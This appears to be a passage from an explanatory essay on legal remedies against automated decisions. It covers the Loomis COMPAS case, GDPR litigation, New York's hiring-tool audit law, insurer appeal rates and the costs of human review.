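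Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score properly because Northpointe kept its method secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because he could check the answers used to calculate his score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court ruled that judges must not let a score determine a sentence. It also required reports to include warnings that the scoring method is secret, that scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the method classified minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

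The Wisconsin court accepted the judge's account of his own reasoning, but a judge can sincerely believe that a score made no difference and still be wrong. The EU court in the SCHUFA case looked at what lenders usually did, which at least allows someone to check such a claim against a record of many decisions. Loomis's lawyers would still have needed the scoring method to show that his own score was wrong, and checking his answers was a poor substitute.

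### Do people use these rights?

Few people seem to use their legal rights against automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) covers a little over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and related documents from roughly the first four years of the regulation. A single large lender can make more automated decisions than that in a minute. There has also been little litigation over hiring software in the United States. Claims Journal reports that experts blame the complexity of such cases and many applicants' not knowing that an employer used AI.

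Laws that require employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools have not always worked. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to audit certain hiring tools for bias, publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do.

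People who appeal often win. In 2023, patients or doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of private Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve care in advance, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to KFF. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

Of 1,000 refusals, about 117 were appealed and 96 were overturned. If all the other refusals were correct, insurers were wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate was 82 per cent. The true rate is probably between the two, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but many of them give up. The same problem arose in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where the two sides gave reversal rates of 58.6 and 3.3 per cent for the same benefits system because they counted different decisions.

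An agency could measure its true error rate by choosing refusals at random and having an independent panel decide them again, including those that nobody challenged.

Lawsuits also take a long time. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018 and got the EU court's answer in December 2023. Mobley sued in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against him. The Contrarian argues that enforcement depends on lawsuits and that the poor, the sick and the disabled are the least able to bring them. Joint cases like the one in Idaho help because one ruling can change the result for people who never complained.

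### Would stricter rules delay useful systems?

In *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (2018), Nick Wallace and Daniel Castro argued that a right to human review would raise the cost of AI and discourage companies from using it, since they often automate decisions to save labour. Delaying a better system can also harm the public. If Ruth's agency handles 100,000 claims a year and the new model makes 30 mistakes per 1,000 instead of 80, delaying it by a year means 5,000 more wrong decisions.

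The argument is weaker for systems that nobody has tested. A rule forcing Australia to settle its own lawyers' doubts about income averaging before it launched Robodebt would have spared hundreds of thousands of people, even if it had caused a long delay. A short mandatory test before launch might stop a bad system altogether while delaying good ones only a little.

Human review need not cost much either. Suppose the agency pays €40 for an official to decide a claim and €1 for a machine, as in the earlier example, and the machine refuses 20,000 of the 100,000 claims. Automation saves €3.9 million a year in processing. If 12 per cent of the people refused ask for a human decision, the reviews cost €96,000. If an official decides every refused claim again, the reviews cost €800,000, about a fifth of the saving, but they also reach people who would never have appealed.

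Chang argues that liability would not ruin vendors, because staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades and are still in business, and companies that supply only a tool would not be agents at all. Vendors and employers can also agree in their contracts who pays if an applicant wins. This is persuasive about large vendors such as Workday, but a small vendor may not be able to promise to cover a customer's losses, so the rule could leave employers with fewer vendors to choose from. That would increase the concentration that made Omar's ten rejections so likely.

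The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but employers and agencies can keep using these systems in the meantime, subject to the GDPR and existing discrimination laws. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.
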